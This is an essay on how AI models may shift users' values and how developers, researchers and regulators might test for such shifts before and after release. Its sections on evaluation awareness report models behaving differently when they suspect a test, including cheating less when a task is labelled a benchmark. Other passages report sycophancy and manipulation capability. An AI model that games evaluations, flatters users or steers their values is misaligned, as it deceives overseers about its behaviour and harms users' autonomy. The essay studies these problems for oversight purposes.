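To compute the weighted sum, the present self must know roughly how much a later self will value something. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) argues that for some experiences this is impossible. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. It is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences.

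Paul starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. She still doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't know whether she will find it joyful or frightening, or how much she will value it. Paul thinks people without children are in the same position regarding parenthood, so if they decide by imagining what having a child would be like for them, the decision is not rational, whatever they choose.

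*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that this is too pessimistic because similar experiences can give us partial knowledge of a new one, which is often enough to estimate its value. Ruth could have learned something by letting her sister run her life for a month, but she never faced a single big choice that would have prompted her to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as also transforming people little by little, rather than through any single coffee date.

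Paul's argument applies less strongly to Maya because the main reason for her change is what happens to animals. She can learn about that without knowing how it will feel to care about them.

*Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) extends the problem to collective plans. Developers may not be able to get around it by asking early users what a new assistant is like to live with, because the users it has changed most may also be the most likely to recommend it. Their testimony has the same weakness as judging a shift by the values people hold after it.

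### How the change came about

The researcher Nora Ammann focuses on how a person's values changed, which avoids having to choose between the earlier and later values. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI is increasingly able to cause both kinds. *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, develops the idea through three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and coercion to make its members love jazz. The third case is less clear: the person watches jazz videos that a recommender system keeps supplying. Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

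Ammann adds that an AI can do wrong by preventing a legitimate change. Maya's assistant would have done wrong if it had kept steering her back to her old recipes because its records showed that she liked steak.

Standards of this kind come down to about four questions, which do seem to separate the two users.

| Question | Maya | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Did she have reasons? | Yes. She learned how farms treat animals. | Partly. The assistant chose well, but that doesn't show that deciding for oneself is unimportant. |
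| Could she notice the influence? | Yes. The conversations were about animals. | Hardly. No conversation was about her independence. |
| Could she resist or reverse it? | Yes. She could argue back, and she can change her mind. | Less and less, as she got out of practice. |
| Did she meet other views? | Only if the assistant or somebody else offered them. | No. The subject never came up. |

The answers would change with the details. Suppose the assistant had shown Maya distressing pictures when she was lonely and left out everything farmers say in their defence, while Ruth had compared its decisions with her own for a year, talked it over with friends, and gone without it one week a month. Maya would fail and Ruth would pass. People who disagree about meat can still agree on this verdict, which is a large advantage for a company with customers on both sides.

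Scholars disagree about whether a value shift can be harmful when nobody meant to cause it. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often missing when an algorithm selects what people see. He proposes asking whether people act for genuine reasons, and whether those reasons fit their wider commitments and plans. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, also argue that an unnoticed shift can alienate people from their own identity even if nobody manipulated them. Aboodi replies that without manipulation there is no separate problem, and that the concern with authenticity is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

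Ruth's case supports Buijsman and colleagues, because nobody set out to change her and something still seems to have gone wrong. But people pick up values from friends and colleagues without noticing, and usually no one minds, so a failure to notice can't be enough on its own to make a shift harmful. Aboodi's point about culture is also somewhat persuasive, since a community that prizes deference to its elders may see nothing odd in Ruth's trust. However, Buijsman and colleagues note that language models lean towards American values, which gives people elsewhere more reason to care about shifts they haven't noticed.

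Lang applies a process standard to the design of an AI adviser. If a lapsed vegetarian tells her adviser that she no longer minds eating meat, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses. Lang thinks the adviser should ask for her reasons and give its own, without insisting on her old values or accepting the new ones unquestioningly. It should expect more justification if the change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. This would protect Maya from a rash conversion but might do little for Ruth, who changed by small steps. To detect her change, the adviser would have to compare her current values with a record from long before, as well as with last week's. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang 2025) responds to a more political objection from Queloz, who fears that such advisers could manipulate users where power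 is unequal.

### Can opinions drift while the right values stay put?

None of these standards determines whether Maya's new values are better than her old ones. Van de Poel says a value shift can be progress, regress or morally neutral, or we may be unsure how to judge it. He compares two accounts of what values are, which differ on what could make such a judgment correct.

Realists hold that values do not depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, Maya has moved closer to the truth if animals matter as much as she now believes, and Ruth has moved away from it if independence really is important, however content she is. But it is difficult to find out what the truth about values is. Van de Poel also says that realists have trouble explaining why values motivate people and why people disagree about them so much.

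On a desire-based account, a person's values are what she wants. This makes values easier to discover and explains why they motivate people. But it also means that values change when desires do, so once Ruth stops wanting to make her own decisions, there may be no basis for saying she is mistaken. Most defenders therefore appeal to refined desires, such as those a person would have if she were fully informed, or her desires about her own desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants not to want one.

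Van de Poel describes another refinement by the philosopher Graham Oddie. People who care about each other adjust their desires to one another's, and under fairly modest conditions the group ends up wanting the same things. But if one member cares only about himself, the others may adapt completely to him. An AI that influenced its users without adjusting to them might have a similar effect, although Oddie's argument is about people.

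Van de Poel concludes that no satisfying account can reduce values entirely to desires. He suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, so that a shift is justified if new information or experience supports it. Maya's beliefs meet this standard fairly easily. Ruth has new experience too. The assistant has chosen well for a year, which is good evidence that it is competent, and her relief may even be some evidence that making decisions added less to her life than she had thought. But her experience is much weaker evidence that nobody needs to direct their own life.

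He also holds that explaining a value shift does not settle whether it was good. He thinks people's views of acceptable sex changed after the contraceptive pill arrived, but he sees nothing that would have changed what *was* acceptable. Process standards can still matter to a realist, because the origin of a belief can affect how far we should trust it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that cast doubt on values by appealing to their evolutionary origins. If Ruth's new attitude arose because training rewarded the assistant for repeat business, her holding it is very weak evidence that it is true.

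### What each view implies for alignment

| View | What the AI should serve | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | The values users held before they used it | Value lock-in |
| Later values | Whatever users approve of afterwards | It pays to manipulate them |
| Weighted selves | A weighted sum across past, present and predicted selves | Someone has to choose the weights and predict the later values |
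| Process | Users' values as they develop, within limits on how the AI may influence them | People can reason their way to something terrible |
| Desire-based account | What users want, or would want if they were informed | The AI can move its own target |
| Realism | The correct values, whatever users think | The developer's mistakes become everyone's |

The last row raises the question of who decides. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which calls for AI that promotes human flourishing, asks when such a system may resist a person's stated preferences for her long-term good, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define that good. A realist can believe that correct values exist without trusting an AI company to know them.

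Influence on preferences is a problem under most of these views. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that requirements on developers should increase with their AI's power over what people want. Developers would have to provide disclosure, ways to contest and reverse the influence, and measures of well-being that do not rely on how much people use the product. This is sensible because it doesn't require settling the metaethics first.

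Process standards are the easiest to check before release because a tester doesn't need to predict Maya's later values or know how much animals matter. The tester only needs to read test conversations and check whether the assistant gave evidence, mentioned the other side and left the conclusion to the user. Developers can also train models to meet such standards. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes written standards under which an AI may influence people only through evidence, demonstration and argument, and should present several perspectives and encourage people to check for themselves.

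Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate conversations on a four-level scale. For value judgements, the scale runs from an AI helping users clarify their own values to users systematically handing over their moral judgement. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose test, because a rater who always chose the second-lowest level would pass it on every conversation except the most severe ones. But the study shows that researchers can at least attempt the measurement without a theory of what is good.

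Ruth's assistant might pass such a check, because in any single conversation it would list the pros and cons of the new job and she would tell it to choose. The problem appears only over many months. A faultless process can also end badly. A man might read widely, hear every objection, remain free to stop at any time, and still conclude that the suffering of foreigners doesn't matter. A developer that wants warning of cases like his has to name in advance some outcomes it would count as bad however people reached them, and accept that later generations may think it chose the wrong ones.

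## What can be tested before release, and what only during early use?

Most tests that developers run before a release cover one conversation at a time, and Ruth's assistant could pass all of them. The tests and rules described below deal with related problems, such as manipulation, flattery and unhealthy dependence, but none of them measures users' values before and after they use a model.

### What developers and governments check

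Google DeepMind comes closest to testing for a value shift. In September 2025 it added "harmful manipulation" to the dangers it tracks, and a representative said that its new tests involved human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Under the current version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for this danger if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely. The company assesses every new frontier model before its first general release. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and its internal reviewers must accept it before release. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research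 on the subject is at an early stage.

The tests on people are randomized experiments, using a design Google DeepMind (2026) described in March. Researchers measure each participant's attitude, then randomly assign people to explicit steering by an AI, non-explicit steering, or no AI. Afterwards they measure the attitude again and observe what people do. They also measure how often the model uses manipulative tactics and how well those tactics work. The design would test value shifts well if it used a values questionnaire instead of the attitude questions and added a follow-up round some months later. The published version has no follow-up round and ends with a debriefing.

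Even then, the threshold would not catch what happened to Ruth, because it covers misuse that could cause severe, large-scale harm, and nobody misused her assistant. Google DeepMind's reviewers may also consider whether rival models are equally capable and less well protected, since the company's own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for one dangerous capability, but it works badly for value shifts. If five companies' assistants all push people in the same direction, each company can truthfully say that its own makes little difference. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

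Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion need not be intentional. However, the ban does not require developers to measure anything before release. Regulators would have to show a forbidden technique, an impaired decision and significant harm. Ruth's case probably involves no forbidden technique, and perhaps no significant harm.

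The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the Act's other requirements. For the most capable models, every signatory must assess the risks of harmful manipulation, mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harmful manipulation here covers strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, evaluate the model against them, and may not release it if they judge the risk unacceptable. They can largely choose whom to test and for how long, so a company could comply without following any user for a month.

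Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on testing published with the model, describes one such test. Anthropic tested how well a version without safeguards could run influence campaigns against simulated targets. The score fell within the range for the company's "Tier 2" manipulation threshold. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because the targets were not people and the test appeared to be saturated, meaning so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models. The company then went ahead with the release. Its caution about the result is justified, but a test can do little to delay a release if even a high score is inconclusive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's system card, makes a related complaint about biological risks, asking what score would have crossed the company's threshold.

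Other tests cover how assistants treat vulnerable users. In an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared the August 15, 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one it launched on October 3. One set of tests covered emotional reliance, using another AI model to check the replies for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI built these tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Anthropic tests how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and how often it tells users what they want to hear. These tests measure only what the chatbot writes, so they could miss a lonely person becoming dependent on a chatbot whose replies all follow policy.

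The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models independently of the companies that develop them. It is a government research organisation, not a regulator, so it can advise a developer to delay a release but cannot order a delay. By the time of its first trends report, AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems, in areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. In June 2026, it published its Human Influence team's RealityTest, which checks in five languages, in text and speech, whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks.

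AISI researchers also led a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), which tested how well 19 language models could change the political attitudes of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. When the researchers followed up with some participants a month later, roughly two fifths of the effect remained. The study measured attitudes to political issues, not values, but it shows that a public body can test models on very large numbers of people and follow up with some of them.

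### Why a clean result can mislead

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The research report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

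A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found signs in 43 percent of its Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

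In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards, a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work.

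Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved its score substantially in opposite directions.

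The two results are compatible if models respond mainly to what they think a test is measuring, since peralice's extra line also revealed the purpose. A model that recognises a test for flattery will probably flatter less than usual, while one that mistakes it for a test of friendliness might flatter more. Recognising the test could lead to a large underestimate. Suppose an assistant flatters users in 10 percent of real conversations, but in only 2 percent of those it takes to be tests of flattery. If it recognises 96 percent of the test conversations, evaluators will measure a rate of about 2.3 percent (0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 10), less than a quarter of the true one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

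Trials with ordinary users should have less of this problem, because someone worried about a real job offer writes much as any other user would. But trials take time, and models are soon replaced. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Mowshowitz was reviewing the card for its successor ten weeks later. A three-month trial that began when Mythos 5.1 was released would have produced its results after the successor came out.

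A product can also change while the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions it receives on claude.ai, so a business that uses the model without them gives its customers a somewhat different assistant. A new memory feature might affect users' values more than a new model would, because it lets an assistant use what it learned about a user in later conversations. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version only if the model's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement, and adding a memory feature might not meet that condition.

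### What people wrote about Google Glass

Early users and onlookers can raise issues that nobody thought to test. In 2013 Google began selling its Glass spectacles to a limited group of "Explorers" in the United States, well before any general release. The philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek saw this as a chance to study a technology just as it was entering society. For *Ethics from Within* (2019), they analysed online writing about Glass to see how people used the idea of privacy.

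Kudina and Verbeek hold that technologies affect how people understand their values, starting as soon as people encounter a device or imagine living with it. A researcher can therefore observe the new understanding as it forms instead of guessing at it. They offer this as a partial solution to the Collingridge dilemma, because researchers get the evidence while the design is still fairly easy to change. With Google Glass, people were already discussing bystanders' privacy as well as the wearer's.

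The method takes few resources, and it can detect when people reinterpret a value, which a questionnaire with fixed wording tends to miss. It can't show how common the new understanding is, because people who post comments are not typical of the public. It also can't show that anyone's values changed, because someone who objects to a stranger's camera may always have wanted to go unnoticed and never had to say so. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015, so we can't know whether this way of talking about privacy would have become common if the device had succeeded.

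With AI, the method would probably work best for features that affect other people. When an assistant starts answering its owner's messages, her friends may argue on forums about whether this is honest, and researchers can read those arguments. To tell whether the meaning of "honest" had changed, they would also need posts on the same forums from before the feature existed. Ruth's loss of interest in making her own decisions would leave hardly any trace in such posts.

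### Reading real conversations

Companies can also study real conversations, which largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. In the largest published study of possible harm to users' judgement, Sharma and colleagues had AI models screen and rate a week of Claude conversations.

Sharma and colleagues found few severe cases. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Cases where a user systematically handed over moral judgement to the AI were rarer, but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure, would have between 10,000 and 76,000 such cases every day.

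The risk varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some conversations about relationships, users had the AI write their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. The rate was about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, but below 1 percent for software development, which made up some 40 percent of all use. A company that tests a new assistant on its own engineers will therefore mostly see low-risk use.

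Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around then, but the researchers could not tell whether they caused the increase. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. A growing willingness to defer to AI could itself be part of a value shift, but researchers cannot identify its cause from logs without a comparison group.

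Logs are more useful for finding faults that a developer can correct. In another study of real use, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations where people asked for guidance, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. Anthropic then built training examples from the situations that most often led to sycophancy. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving guidance on relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic learned from early use, but users of the older models had already received sycophantic responses.

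For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues worked with single conversations, so they usually could not tell what a user valued, let alone whether those values had changed over the past year. A company could ask volunteers to let it link their conversations over many months and compare these with their answers to a values questionnaire. The volunteers would not represent all users, but a researcher could see if a volunteer moved from asking about the pros and cons of a job to asking which job to take.

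### How a staged release would work

A staged release can combine a long trial with the study of real conversations. The developer first recruits, say, 4,000 volunteers. All of them fill in a values questionnaire and answer some more specific questions, for example about whether people ought to make big decisions themselves and what they think others believe about this. The developer then randomly selects half of them to get the new assistant straight away, while the rest wait six months. Both groups answer the questions again at regular intervals. The estimated effect is the difference between their changes:

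effect = (later score − first score in the early group) − (later score − first score in the waiting group)

Suppose the average importance people give to deciding for themselves falls from 4.8 to 4.5 in the early group and from 4.8 to 4.7 in the waiting group. The effect is −0.3 − (−0.1), or −0.2. Without the waiting group, the developer would have blamed the assistant for the whole 0.3-point fall, although part of it must have come from something else, such as the news or other AI products.

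The developer should write the stopping rules before the trial begins, because a company with a launch date can easily explain away an unwelcome result. The rules in the table allow the importance people place on deciding for themselves to fall by at most 0.1 standard deviations. They are designed for a trial with 2,000 people in each group and five planned checks of the data. Checking five times at the usual 5 percent level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14 percent. The ranges therefore extend 2.41 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, which brings that chance back to 5 percent.

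| Estimated fall | Plausible range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A rise of 0.07 to a fall of 0.09 | Offer the assistant to more people. |
| 0.06 | A rise of 0.02 to a fall of 0.14 | Stay at the present size and collect more data. |
| 0.20 | A fall of 0.12 to 0.28 | Pause the release and investigate. |

During a pause, the developer would read a sample of conversations and apply the process standards to find out why the shift happened. If concern for animals had crossed its limit because many users had learned what Maya learned, the developer might well decide to continue, since a shift can cross its limit without being harmful. Drug trials have independent committees that see the data as they come in and can recommend stopping. Such a committee is even more necessary for an assistant, because the company earns money from some of the changes being monitored, such as a growing habit of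 delegating.

The hardest part is finding a comparison group, since over a billion people already use AI. The waiting group will keep using the previous model or a competitor's. If 60 percent of that group use an assistant that has the same effect as the new one, a true fall of 0.20 will look like a fall of 0.08, and the developer will keep collecting data when it ought to pause. Many people still use no AI, but most of them have chosen not to, and they may differ from users in the values the trial is meant to measure.

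In practice, a developer can usually compare a new model only with the one before it. This is worth doing, but it allows values to drift a little with each version. If ten successive models each lower the importance users place on deciding for themselves by 0.03 standard deviations, every one would pass a large enough trial, but the total drop would be 0.3. A developer could guard against this by keeping a randomly chosen group of volunteers on an old model for several years and comparing each new model with the old one. The volunteers' assistant would become increasingly outdated, and many would probably also use a better one.

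### Designing for values that may change

Some shifts will escape all of these checks. Van de Poel therefore proposes designing technologies so that people can still adjust them if their values change. In *Design for Value Change* (2021), he describes three features that help. A technology is adaptable if people can alter it later, flexible if they can use it in different ways without altering it, and robust if it still serves people acceptably when their values change.

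An adaptable assistant might let its developer switch off the memory feature without rebuilding the product. A flexible one might let users choose whether it recommends an option, only lists the arguments, or asks them to write down their own view first. Ruth could then go back to making her own decisions without giving up the assistant. A hospital that wanted its use of AI to be robust could have radiologists read some scans before seeing the AI's output. If people later came to value unaided judgement again, some doctors would still be able to exercise it.

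These measures all have drawbacks. If a hospital handles 200,000 scans a year and its radiologists read 5 percent of them unaided first, at ten minutes each, that takes about 1,670 hours, or one radiologist's working year. Patients can still benefit from the AI, because it can check the scans afterwards, but the hospital pays for a skill that it may never need. Settings that give users more choice also make a product harder to use, and most people keep the defaults. If Ruth's assistant had offered all three options, she would probably have picked the one that recommends an answer.

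The ability to change an assistant after release also gives power to whoever controls the changes. A company could use the same overnight updates that make an assistant less pushy to make it pushier, and a government might order it to. Removing a feature can also hurt users who have built their work or friendships around it. Developers that publish a model's weights avoid some of these problems, but only because they can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

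A more basic difficulty is that an adaptable assistant will adapt to values it helped to create. If Ruth and millions of others stop caring about making their own decisions, customers will ask for an assistant that decides more. A developer that treats this demand as a warning must be willing to hold back a change that satisfied customers want while it investigates why they want it.
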